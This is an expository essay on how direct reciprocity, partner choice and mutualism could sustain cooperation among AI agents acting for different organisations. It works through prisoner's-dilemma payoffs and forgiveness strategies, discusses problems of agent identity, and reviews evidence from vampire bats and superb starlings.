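# Reciprocity, partner choice and mutualism as bases for cooperation among AI agents

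## Three ways cooperation can pay, and how to tell them apart

Cooperation here means an act that costs the actor something (c) and gives another party a larger benefit (b). Two parties who both cooperate end up better off than two who both refuse, since each loses c and gains b. Each would do better still by taking the benefit and giving nothing, which is why cooperation between unrelated parties needs explaining. The best-known explanation is direct reciprocity, helping those who help in return. Robert Trivers proposed it in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), and Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton gave it its standard model in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981). Biologists have since described other routes to cooperation. A party may leave a bad partner for a better one (partner choice), or helping may leave the helper better off whatever the partner does (mutualism).

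The question now arises in practice with AI agents. An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes a general instruction and carries out a plan with many steps under little supervision. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for such systems, describes agents in finance, healthcare and corporate IT that run transactions and start other agents across organisational boundaries, mostly without continuous human oversight. Agents working for different organisations therefore meet, and those organisations' interests may differ.

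### Why two obedient agents can still fail each other

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose two retailers in different countries each run a purchasing agent, and the agents agree to vet suppliers for each other, each in its own country. An agent can save almost all the computing time a careful report takes by sending a sloppy one, which looks much the same on arrival. Each agent serves its own principal best by sending sloppy reports and receiving careful ones.

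This can go wrong even if neither agent disobeys anyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. If one retailer owned both agents, neither would be tempted to shirk, because the same company would bear every cost and receive every benefit. The agents could still fail, but through miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American convention for making way for emergency vehicles (pull right) and another on the Indian one (pull left). Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Unlike those models, which had nothing to gain from blocking the road, the retailers' agents gain from shirking, and better communication alone won't remove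 that incentive.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by defecting (here, sending the sloppy report) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The standard example has these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
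| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from giving both players 1 to start with, then taking 1 from each player who cooperates and giving 2 to that player's partner, so the cost of cooperating is c = 1 and the benefit is b = 2. Theorists often drop the starting 1 and call the result the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* gives its payoffs as b − c for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, b for a lone defector and −c for the defector's partner. Dropping the starting 1 doesn't change either player's best move, because it lowers every payoff by the same amount.

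Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it is the better move whatever the partner does. Against a partner who cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a partner who defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting saves the agent c = 1 in either case, so it gains nothing from guessing its partner's move. When both agents reason this way, they earn a total of 2 instead of the 4 they would earn if both cooperated.

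Current language models behave as the table predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes this game, tested six models on four such dilemmas. When they played each game once, with nothing added, all the models defected throughout, whether large or small and with or without extended reasoning. Such agents will cooperate out of self-interest only if something about the situation changes.

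### Three things that can change

One possibility is that the two agents meet again. Direct reciprocity, in the narrow sense, means helping a particular partner on condition that this partner helps in return. The classic strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A purchasing agent that follows it sends careful reports for as long as careful reports come back, and answers a sloppy one with a sloppy one. Shirking then saves 1 today and puts tomorrow's help at risk, and whether that is a bad bargain depends on the continuation probability w, the chance that the same pair meets again after the current round. The test question for direct reciprocity is: *would the helper stop helping if this partner stopped returning help?*

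Under partner choice, agents leave poor partners or select good ones, instead of rewarding and punishing a fixed partner. The disappointed agent takes its business to a third retailer's agent rather than sending a sloppy report in reply, and the shirker loses the relationship. The test is whether the helper would go elsewhere. The threat of leaving works only if the helper can go elsewhere and the shirker is worse off for being left. *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping* (Bshary and Bergmüller, 2008) explains that the second condition requires the cheater to belong to the more plentiful side of the market, so that it spends some time without a partner after a desertion. A shirker that finds a new partner within a second loses very little.

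Mutualism is cooperation that pays the helper without any conditional repayment. Say that each careful report also brings its sender's own principal a gain g, because that principal buys from the same suppliers. The choice against a cooperating partner is now between 2 + g and 3, and against a defecting partner between g and 1. Once g exceeds 1, the cost of the effort, cooperating is the better move in both cases, and the game has stopped being a prisoner's dilemma. The partner's benefit is then a by-product of something worth doing anyway. Bshary and Bergmüller give jackals that hunt together as an animal example. (They themselves reserve the word "mutualism" for cooperation between species, as many ecologists do. The sense here ignores species.) The test question is: *would the helper help anyway?*

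All three questions call for the same experiment: stop the helper from getting anything in return and see how it responds. *The Reciprocity Controversy* (Carter, 2014) describes studies of fish, plants, fungi and bacteria in which one partner could receive help but not give it back. This is easier to do with AI agents because an experimenter can script the other player to defect from any chosen round.

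An agent that would leave a bad partner can't show it in a test with only one partner available, so the experiment has to run both with and without alternatives. One relationship can also pass two of the tests. On coral reefs, "client" fish visit small cleaner fish that eat their parasites but sometimes cheat by biting off healthy mucus. According to Bshary and Bergmüller, clients with several cleaning stations within reach switch to another after a bad visit, and clients also chase cheating cleaners, which then treat the same client better next time. Finally, an agent that keeps helping a partner who gives nothing may have a mutualistic stake in the outcome, or it may be exploited. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so the only way to distinguish them is to check whether its payoff would have been higher if it had stopped.

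Three further terms lie close to these:

- Indirect reciprocity is helping those known to have helped others, which needs a shared record or reputation.
- Pseudoreciprocity is investing in a partner because what it then does for its own sake also benefits the investor. Plants that feed ants are the usual example, since the ants defend their food source and the plant along with it.
- Kin selection favours helping relatives because they carry copies of the helper's genes.

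Some biologists count partner choice as a form of reciprocity. Carter points out that Trivers did so in his 1971 paper, where a cheated individual can "switch friends" by moving its exchanges to new partners. Carter's glossary also puts both under reciprocity. Common usage is narrower and limits the word to rewarding and punishing a single partner. Bshary and Bergmüller classify partner switching as pseudoreciprocity, because leaving a cheater is already in the leaver's own interest. The narrow sense is more useful for AI agents because the two mechanisms need different conditions. Two agents whose principals have tied them together for a year can reciprocate even though neither can leave. In an open marketplace, an agent may have a thousand alternatives but is unlikely to meet any given one again, so it can switch partners easily but has little chance to reciprocate. Someone who wants cooperation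 in either setting has to know which condition is missing, and that is harder to see when one word covers both mechanisms.

### What counts as "this partner"

Two of the test questions assume that a helper can recognize its partner. A fish or a bird does this by eyesight and memory. A deployed AI agent has several layers, and "the same partner" can mean something different at each.

The lowest layer is the model, which is the trained network. An operator configures it with standing instructions and tools, then runs it. An instance is one running copy, with its own context and memory. Otsuka and colleagues note that a single configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, and that no one can ensure an instance is unique without binding it to particular hardware. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) treats every copy as a distinct instance that diverges from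 its parent over time and should have its own identifier.

Memory is a separate component, and by default many agents keep none between sessions. An agent can meet yesterday's partner and have no record of the earlier meeting unless its operator stored one. A stored memory can be edited, and the model that reads it can be replaced. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) describes a deployed agent as an identity, an editable memory and a set of procedures, bound to a reasoning system and a host that can both change. Memory also doesn't establish which copy is the original. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that two copies can hold identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, while only one has the authority to continue as the agent.

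The principal is the most stable layer, and it receives the payoffs in the table. If one instance of a retailer's agent shirks today and another is running tomorrow, a partner that withholds help from the second still hurts the retailer that profited from the first. But the partner has to link both instances to the same retailer, and it often has little evidence for doing so. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give their agents their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

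Even counting the agents can be hard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. Writing about liability, they distinguish tying each action to a human principal from sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. They argue that a penalty on the wrong unit deters nobody. Likewise, a purchasing agent won't deter a shirker if it stops helping the wrong unit.

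### A standard of judgement

Axelrod and Hamilton tested whether reciprocity could get started in a population without cooperation, thrive among a wide range of other strategies, and resist invasion once established. The Ford School's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation* lists these criteria as initial viability, robustness and stability. Similarly, a basis for cooperation among deployed agents should survive self-interested optimisation, errors, newcomers and changes of partner.

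Optimisation comes first because principals choose their agents and keep the ones that perform. If versions that shirk earn more, they will spread, no matter how considerate the first release was. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain with each other. They warn that this freedom to choose goals could lead to a race to the bottom. The cooperating agent therefore has to be the one that a principal interested only in its own returns would keep.

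Errors are certain to occur because the same model can give different outputs on the same input, messages go missing, and an honest report can look careless. Theory has not always allowed for errors. Carter quotes Trivers complaining in 2006 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma had become highly artificial. It assumed no mistakes, two possible moves and costs that never vary, and Trivers said that almost all of these simplifications had turned out to matter. AI agents interact so quickly that a basis for cooperation that cannot recover from one misread message will probably fail within a day.

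Honest newcomers need a way in, but dishonest ones must not be able to keep exploiting the trust they are given. Dishonest newcomers are easy to create in software, because an agent can go through an identity reset, abandoning its name and record and returning under a new name. In the standard example, a defector that exploits a trusting partner and resets before the next round earns 3 each time, while honest agents paired with each other earn 2 each.

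Partners also change for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as when a firm switches vendors, a contract ends, or an operator retires a model. Cooperation that depends on a long history between two particular agents loses that history each time. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation repeated play had produced among their language models fell drastically once the co-players varied.

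## How direct reciprocity works and what it requires

Trivers introduced the idea of direct reciprocity in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* with the example of a drowning man. The man has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a rescuer runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning along with him. Jumping in therefore lowers the man's risk of death by 45 percentage points and raises the rescuer's by 5. The two may one day swap places, so jumping in lowers the rescuer's overall risk of death if it has a better than one-in-nine chance of earning a rescue in return.

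The man would do even better by accepting rescue and never rescuing anyone. Trivers argued that natural selection can work against such cheaters. *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* applies this argument to cleaning symbioses, warning cries in birds and exchanges of help among humans.

In the model that Axelrod and Hamilton published ten years later, two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, another follows with probability w, so neither player knows which round will be the last. A strategy in this repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play, so the players have far more than two options, including strategies that make their help depend on what the partner has done.

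### How likely the next meeting has to be

The simplest strategy to analyse, which game theorists call Grim, cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects in every later round. The algebra is shortest with the donation-game payoffs.

1. Two Grim players earn b − c in every round they play. The second round takes place with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on. Each player's expected total is (b − c)(1 + w + w² + …), which equals (b − c)/(1 − w).
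2. A player who defects against Grim in the first round earns b. From then on Grim always defects, so the best the player can do is defect too and earn nothing. The total is b.
3. Cooperating is at least as good if (b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, and this simplifies to wb ≥ c, or w ≥ c/b.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the result. After any run of mutual cooperation, the players face the same future as they did at the start, so the same comparison applies.

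*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives w > c/b as the rule for direct reciprocity. An agent that defects saves c now but forfeits a later benefit b, which it would have received with probability w. The rule is met when the expected loss, wb, is greater than c.

In the standard example, steady cooperation earns 2/(1 − w) and defection earns 3 + w/(1 − w), so the threshold for w is 1/2. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), as *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes, so the two purchasing agents need an average of two exchanges, counting the first. The threshold depends heavily on how much the help is worth to the recipient compared with what the helper gives up. If a careful report is worth ten times what the helper gives up, w need only be 0.1. If it is worth only a tenth more, w must be about 0.91, which means an average of eleven exchanges.

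Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly than Grim, so it must also deter a player who defects once, cooperates through one round of punishment, and then returns to mutual cooperation. In the donation game this player earns b and then −c, while a player who keeps cooperating earns b − c twice, so the threshold is again w ≥ c/b. The two strategies can have different thresholds under other payoffs. According to *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023), Axelrod and Hamilton used 5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. With those payoffs Grim needs w ≥ 1/2, but tit-for-tat needs w ≥ 2/3, because the defector gains 2 points and is punished for only one round.

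### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran, in which submitted programs played the repeated game against each other. Tit-for-tat was the shortest program in the first tournament and had the highest average score. It won again in the second, against entrants who knew about its earlier success. But how well a strategy scores depends on the other entrants. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak point out in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. *Direct Reciprocity*, a textbook chapter, includes a small tournament in which unconditional defection comes first and tit-for-tat third out of five.

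Errors are a more basic problem. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents have been exchanging careful reports, and one report arrives garbled. The recipient takes it for a defection and sends a sloppy report next time, while the sender, who saw nothing wrong, sends a careful one. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. A second error can restore full cooperation, but it can just as easily lead to mutual defection, which lasts until another error occurs.

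The long-run result follows from one equation. Let e be the probability that a player makes the opposite of its intended move, and let x be the share of rounds in which each player cooperates. A tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 1 − e after its partner has cooperated and with probability e after its partner has defected. In the long run, x = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x). For any e above zero, however small, the only solution is x = 1/2. Two tit-for-tat players end up cooperating as often as two players who toss coins, and in the standard example each averages 1.5 per round instead of 2.

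Cooperation declines more slowly when errors are rare. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the probability of cooperation is still about 68% in the fiftieth round and 57% in the hundredth. This decline hardly matters to a pair that meets twice, but it does matter to software agents that exchange hundreds of messages a day.

Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by forgiving some defections. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and when its partner defects, it still cooperates with probability q. One act of forgiveness is enough to end a round of retaliation. But forgiveness also rewards a partner that defects on purpose, so q can't be too high. In the standard example, a permanent defector earns 3 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 3q + (1 − q). Steady cooperation earns 2, so defection gains nothing as long as 3q + (1 − q) ≤ 2, which means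 q ≤ 1/2. For any b and c, the upper limit on q is 1 − c/b.

That calculation assumes a very long relationship and no errors. The table also assumes a very long relationship, but with one move in a hundred going wrong. The permanent defector makes no mistakes.

| Forgiveness rate q | Cooperation between two such players | What each earns per round | What a permanent defector earns against one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
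| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 1.50 | 1.02 |
| 0.10 | 92% | 1.92 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 1.96 | 1.51 |
| 0.50 | 98% | 1.98 | 2.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenth. Errors lower what the cooperators earn, so the safe limit falls to about 0.49, and at q = 1/2 the permanent defector is slightly ahead. A designer who isn't sure of the payoffs would do well to stay far below the limit.

Shorter relationships can sustain less forgiveness. Forgiving at rate q cancels part of the punishment for defection, so cooperation requires w(1 − q) ≥ c/b. The standard example allows a forgiveness rate of up to 0.44 when w = 0.9, but none when w = 0.5.

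Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, corrects errors without randomizing. It repeats its last move if that move earned at least the payoff for mutual cooperation, and otherwise switches. After a mistake, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues report that the strategy often evolves in simulations if mutual cooperation is profitable enough. In the standard example it is not quite profitable enough, because a permanent defector facing this strategy alternates between 3 and 1, starting with 3, which beats the steady 2 from mutual cooperation for any w below 1.

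### Why repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium even when the relationship is likely to last a long time (w close to 1). If a partner always defects, each act of cooperation costs c and brings nothing back, so the best reply is to defect too. If two agents both start with this policy, neither has a reason to change it.

Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that reciprocity could get started in a population of defectors if reciprocators were clustered and so met each other often enough. In the standard example, suppose a few tit-for-tat players have a fraction f of their interactions with each other and the rest with defectors, while the defectors almost always meet defectors. A tit-for-tat player earns 2/(1 − w) with another tit-for-tat player and w/(1 − w) with a defector, and defectors earn 1/(1 − w) with each other. Tit-for-tat players do better than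 defectors once f exceeds (1 − w)/(2 − w), which is one interaction in eleven at w = 0.9. A little clustering is therefore enough, but a single reciprocator still does worse than the defectors.

Many arrangements between full cooperation and full defection are also stable. The folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, states that any feasible pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least the payoff for mutual defection and the future matters enough. Some of these equilibria favor one player. At w = 0.9 in the standard example, one agent could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every third, with both switching to permanent defection if either breaks the pattern. The first agent averages 1.33 and the second 2.33, but neither gains by deviating.

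A player can also aim for a lopsided result. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that some strategies enforce a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs. With one of these "extortionate" strategies, a player gains twice as much over mutual defection as the partner does, yet the partner's best reply is still to cooperate in every round. Hilbe and colleagues describe experiments in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. The extortionate program outscored each human opponent, but a generous program earned more on average because people were reluctant to reward an unfair partner. When participants were told they were facing a program, this reluctance disappeared and they cooperated equally with both. An AI agent that cares only about its own payoff would also lack this reluctance, which makes extortion less profitable.

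Selection among strategies does not reliably lead to stable cooperation either. In a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat without errors, unconditional cooperators do equally well and can spread by chance. Once they are common, defectors can invade. André (2010), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, traces this weakness to the fact that tit-for-tat leaves unexplained why a past defection should predict the next move. A partner that defected once may be about to cooperate again, in which case retaliating only sets off further retaliation.

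André's example is a player that defects in the first round and follows tit-for-tat afterwards. Against it, tit-for-tat gets stuck in alternating retaliation and earns 0, 3, 0, 3, while an unconditional cooperator earns 0, 2, 2, 2. In the standard example, the unconditional cooperator earns more whenever w exceeds 1/2, the same threshold above which tit-for-tat is worth playing. Most models avoid this problem by assuming that players belong to fixed types, such as defectors and reciprocators, so that one move reveals the type. André prefers to assume that payoffs change over time. A defection then signals that the partner no longer gains from helping, and withholding help makes sense because the partner will probably defect again. Either explanation could apply to a purchasing agent, since its operator may have configured it to shirk or its principal may no longer need the exchange. If the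 sloppy report was a one-off, neither explanation applies and it is better to overlook it.

Which strategies win also depends on the setting. In the simulations that Hilbe and colleagues describe, selection favours strategies that aim for mutual cooperation and punish exploitation when populations are large, the benefit of help is high and errors are rare. Small populations and short games favour strategies that try to outscore the partner, which lead to mutual defection once everyone uses them. Small populations have this effect because a player can succeed by earning more than its few rivals, even if everyone earns little. A principal would create the same pressure if it picked agents for outscoring their counterparts instead of for earning the most.

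### Known endings and easy exits

Suppose the two retailers sign a contract for exactly twelve exchanges. In the twelfth, the agents have no later exchanges to protect, so both do best to send sloppy reports. Both can foresee that nothing they do in the eleventh exchange will change this, so they do best to shirk then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange, back to the first. Rossetti and Hilbe describe this reasoning, known as backward induction, as the standard prediction for any game with a commonly known number of rounds. People don't follow it exactly. According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, many experiments with a finite horizon find that cooperation deteriorates gradually.

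A small chance of renewal is enough to stop the unravelling, even if both agents know when each contract ends, because they don't know which contract will be their last. Suppose each twelve-exchange contract is renewed with probability r, and any defection ends cooperation for good. Shirking in the last exchange of a contract gains 1. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 more per exchange than mutual defection, so shirking also forfeits 12 for each contract that would have followed, or 12r/(1 − r) in expectation. Cooperation therefore holds through the last exchange if r is at least 1/13.

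Punishment is also weaker when a defector can easily leave. The derivation of w ≥ c/b assumes that a defector stays and bears the consequences, but one that can immediately find a new trusting partner avoids retaliation. The relevant probability is then the chance that the defector *has to* deal with the same partner again, which may be far lower than the chance that it could. With partner choice, the same freedom to leave can also let agents punish cheaters by leaving them. A cheater that can reset its identity can escape even where partners seem to be fixed.

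### The five requirements

Direct reciprocity works between self-interested agents only if five conditions hold together:

- The same two parties meet repeatedly, with a continuation probability of at least c/b.
- Each recognises the other as the party it dealt with before.
- Each remembers what the other did. Tit-for-tat needs only the last move, but it needs that for every partner.
- Each has the power to respond, by withholding something the other wants.
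- The end of the relationship is uncertain.

An agent that sometimes fails to recognise or remember a cheater, and so trusts it as it would a stranger, in effect forgives the defection. The condition w(1 − q) ≥ c/b therefore applies, with q as the share of defections that go unanswered for any reason, including sloppy reports that pass for careful ones. With w = 0.9 in the standard example, an agent has to catch and answer about 56% of defections.

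These failures compound. An agent that recognises its partner 80% of the time and detects 80% of sloppy reports responds to only 64% of defections. That leaves almost no room for the generosity it needs to recover from errors. Better records and better checking of reports would therefore help prevent cheating and also give deployed agents more room to forgive.

### Cooperation from recognition alone

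A recent model appears to need fewer conditions. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) obtain high levels of cooperation without relatedness, population structure or explicit reciprocity. They require only that an individual's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent.

In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov explains the model with payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation, 20 for a lone defector, −10 for its partner and 0 for mutual defection. These are donation-game payoffs with b = 20 and c = 10, the same ratio as in the standard example. If each individual applies a single probability of cooperating to everyone, the simulated population collapses into defection within about 500 generations. Morozov and Feigel let the probability depend on the opponent's group, so an individual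 can cooperate with its own group and group three while cheating group two. Selection then acts on these separate responses, and cooperation can emerge.

*Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026) describes two simulated populations followed over 2,000 generations. One tips into near-total cooperation, while the other collapses into selfishness. Morozov told Nautilus that a group which others favour can spread very fast, but that the society eventually collapses if the group's members don't cooperate with each other. Even a cooperative society eventually gives way when a new mutant outcompetes the dominant group, and the cycle starts again.

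Of the five requirements, the model clearly keeps recognition and also keeps repeated meetings, since Morozov and Feigel write that the mechanism needs consistent recognition of opponents over multiple encounters. It keeps part of the power to respond, because individuals can refuse to help some opponents. The only memory it needs is a link between a kind of opponent and a way of treating it. Rutgers, Morozov's university, quotes him as saying that it is enough to remember whom one interacted with and react in the same way. The model doesn't need an uncertain end, because selection over the generations determines which behavior persists, and no individual weighs today's saving against tomorrow's help.

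Such cooperation would fail the test for direct reciprocity if the response depends only on who the opponent is. The helper would keep helping members of a favoured group even after they stopped returning help, at least until selection changed the response. Impostors could therefore exploit the mechanism just by looking like members of a favoured group. Morozov mentions opponents that hide or blur their recognisable features, but leaves them to future research. Tit-for-tat is less vulnerable because it responds to a partner's last move, so an impostor that defects gets only one benefit before the help stops.

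## What has been observed in animals

Biologists have looked for direct reciprocity through field observation, field experiments and studies of captive animals, which give them much more control but may distort behaviour. Observation can show that two animals help each other, but this pattern has several possible causes. Two sisters, or two animals that spend their days side by side, may help each other even if neither keeps track of the help it receives. To find out whether reciprocity is also a cause, researchers need to prevent one animal from returning the other's help.

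### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats live on blood, and *Reciprocity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2019) reports that a bat dies within two to three days without a meal. A bat that comes home hungry can often get blood from a roost-mate, which regurgitates part of its own meal. The blood may save the hungry bat's life, and the donor may need the same help another night, so the case resembles Trivers' drowning man.

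The field observations come from Costa Rica, where Gerald Wilkinson and his co-workers watched wild vampire bats between 1978 and 1983. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984), Wilkinson concluded that sharing depended equally and independently on relatedness and on an index of the opportunity to reciprocate. Most of the observed feedings were between kin. According to *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013), mothers fed their own pups in 70% of 110 observed feedings. In 21 other cases, both the kinship and the roosting habits of the two bats were known. Sixteen of these involved close relatives and only one involved non-relatives, and all 21 pairs were frequent roost-mates. The fieldwork could not compare kinship with help received, because nobody knew how often the recipients had repaid their donors.

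Wilkinson then tested nine captive bats from two wild populations, which he housed together. Only two of them were related to each other. Each night he kept one bat hungry, put it back among fed companions and watched for two hours. He saw 13 donations, 12 of them between bats from the same population. On six occasions, unrelated bats had the chance to feed a hungry bat that had fed them before, and on four of those occasions it got fed. That is more than chance would predict, but six occasions is a very small sample.

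Carter and Wilkinson (2013) later ran a much larger captive experiment, reported in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, in which they fasted 20 bats one at a time over two years. The bats all knew each other from years in a shared flight cage, but their relatedness varied. The experiment produced 204 donations, enough to include both kinship and help received in one statistical model. In the updated analysis in their review, the coefficient was 0.32 for help received and 0.07 for kinship, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Unrelated bats made up 64% of the sharing pairs, close to the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship.

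Carter and Wilkinson designed the experiment to test three rival explanations: that bats feed non-relatives by mistake, that they feed all group members indiscriminately, or that hungry bats harass them into it. The results fit none of these well. *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats* (Carter, 2015) reports that donors often approached the hungry bat and started the grooming and feeding themselves, which is hard to reconcile with harassment.

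An alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss is that bats feed their regular companions and don't track repayment at all. Two bats that prefer each other's company would then give and receive similar amounts. The experiment's results are compatible with this. How much a bat had received from a partner over the whole study predicted its donations better than what it had received recently, and the link with the partner's most recent donation was weak (a correlation of 0.28, visible only after a statistical adjustment). Any stable preference would produce this difference, because an average over two years is less noisy than one night's feeding.

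It is also unclear why kinship matters so much more in the wild than in captivity. Wild bats may form most of their bonds with relatives, whereas the captive bats had the same few companions for years. Another possible reason is that the cage is safe. Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, made donors leave their preferred roost and climb down to an illuminated spot on the cage floor to feed a hungry bat. The donors favoured kin more under these conditions, so ordinary captive trials may understate how much kinship matters in the wild.

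#### Stopping the return

Carter came closest to the decisive test with seven pairs of captive female bats that had a history of sharing. He temporarily prevented the members of each pair from feeding each other, then measured their sharing again. Their bonds appeared unaffected. He concluded that the bats do not play strict tit-for-tat, and that if their help is conditional, it probably depends on several kinds of favour over long periods.

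This is stronger evidence against strict tit-for-tat than against reciprocity in general. Four of the seven pairs were mothers and their adult daughters, who have a reason to help each other anyway. The condition from the previous section, w(1 − q) ≥ c/b, also allows a lot of forgiveness in a long relationship. If a blood meal helps a starving bat ten times as much as giving it harms the donor, and w is 0.95, a bat has to respond to only about one lapse in ten to make cheating unprofitable. An experiment with seven pairs could easily miss responses that rare.

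A related experiment suggests that the bats also had little reason to treat a missing donation as a refusal. Carter and Wilkinson (2015), in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, fasted 14 females six times each and measured what 28 possible donors gave them. During the middle period, the researchers stopped past donors from giving by fasting or removing them, so a donor that gave nothing was hungry or absent.

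The females got less food when they lost a past donor than when they lost a control bat, so other group members did not fully make up for the missing donor. After losing a donor, females that had fed more non-relatives in earlier years had more remaining donors and received more food. This suggests that helping non-relatives gives a bat more possible donors when a relative can't help, a benefit that depends less on any one partner's repayment. However, the comparison is between different bats, and some may have had more donors because they were more sociable.

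#### How bonds begin and what they are worth

Vampire bats start cautiously with strangers. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, introduced unfamiliar females to each other and found that mutual grooming increased before the first food sharing. Few pairs went on to share food, and those that did tended to share in both directions. Carter and Wilkinson describe an earlier trial in which five females caught 20 to 90 kilometres apart groomed each other more and more over several weeks but never shared food. Grooming takes little effort, so a bat that begins with it risks much less than one that begins by giving food to a partner that may give nothing back.

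Cooperative bonds between vampire bats also outlast captivity. In *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, Ripperger and Carter (2021) fitted proximity sensors to 23 bats and released them into their home tree after 21 months in captivity. Pairs that had cooperated more in captivity met more often while foraging in the wild, even after controlling for kinship.

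The same finding strengthens another rival explanation, called fitness interdependence. If bonded bats forage near each other and compete with outsiders, each may gain from keeping the other alive, which would make feeding a partner worthwhile even if the partner never shared blood in return. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* points out that cause and effect are hard to separate, since food sharing could reduce competition between roost-mates, or a lack of competition could allow food sharing to evolve.

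### Superb starlings

The longest record comes from superb starlings in central Kenya. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, a purely observational field study, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) followed nine groups through 40 breeding seasons over 20 years. At the average nest, about five other group members helped the parents by feeding the chicks and guarding them against predators. Of 329 birds with complete life histories, 73% switched between helping and breeding more than once, although biologists generally assume that breeders in such species rarely return to helping and so can't repay their helpers in kind.

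Earl and colleagues saw help returned in 142 of the 528 pairs where it was possible. The average gap between help given and help received was 272 days, or about two breeding seasons. The count proves little by itself, since birds that live in one group for years will sometimes help each other by chance. The helping rates are more informative. Birds in reciprocating pairs helped at a rate 242% higher than birds in other pairs, and 169% higher once the model controlled for kinship. The 95% interval around the second figure is wide, from about 68% to 335%.

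Immigrants drove this effect. Females that stayed in the group where they hatched never bred there, so they had no nest where others could repay them. Among males that stayed, reciprocity and kinship overlapped too much for the model to separate them. Kinship also mattered, especially for birds that stayed, although more than half of the help these birds gave went to non-relatives.

Earl and colleagues checked several other explanations:

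- *Watching bias.* A second analysis, which reshuffled the observations to remove differences in who was present and who was easy to see, gave the same overall result.
- *A general habit of passing help on.* Help from a particular partner predicted a bird's helping much better than the total help it had received from the group.
- *Larger groups.* Starlings survive and breed better in larger groups, so a helper gains from every chick it raises. This would explain helping anyone in the group, but the birds preferred particular unrelated breeders.
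- *Mating.* Male helpers sometimes father chicks in the nests they attend. They account for fewer than 7% of offspring, however, and about half of the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex.

Pseudoreciprocity is harder to exclude. A starling that helps a breeder may benefit just because the breeder survives, stays in the group and keeps acting in its own interest. Earl and colleagues accept this difficulty, since biologists can nearly always think of another by-product benefit, but argue that pseudoreciprocity can operate alongside reciprocity.

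Observational data of this kind cannot show that a starling stops helping a partner that doesn't help in return. The model only tested whether the partner had helped at any time during the study, before or afterwards, so two birds with a lasting preference for each other would produce the same result as two birds that each responded to what the other did. There are also few observations of any single pair. At least half of the pairs appeared together on only one day of observation, so nobody could see what a bird did after its help went unreturned.

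Studies can also miss reciprocity when they have too little data. In this study, three breeding seasons were enough to detect a preference for kin, but detecting reciprocal helping took at least 27, and its estimated effect was still rising after 40. A ten-year study of the same birds would have found only kin selection. However, Earl and colleagues note that later work questioned an apparent case of reciprocity in another cooperative breeder, the green woodhoopoe.

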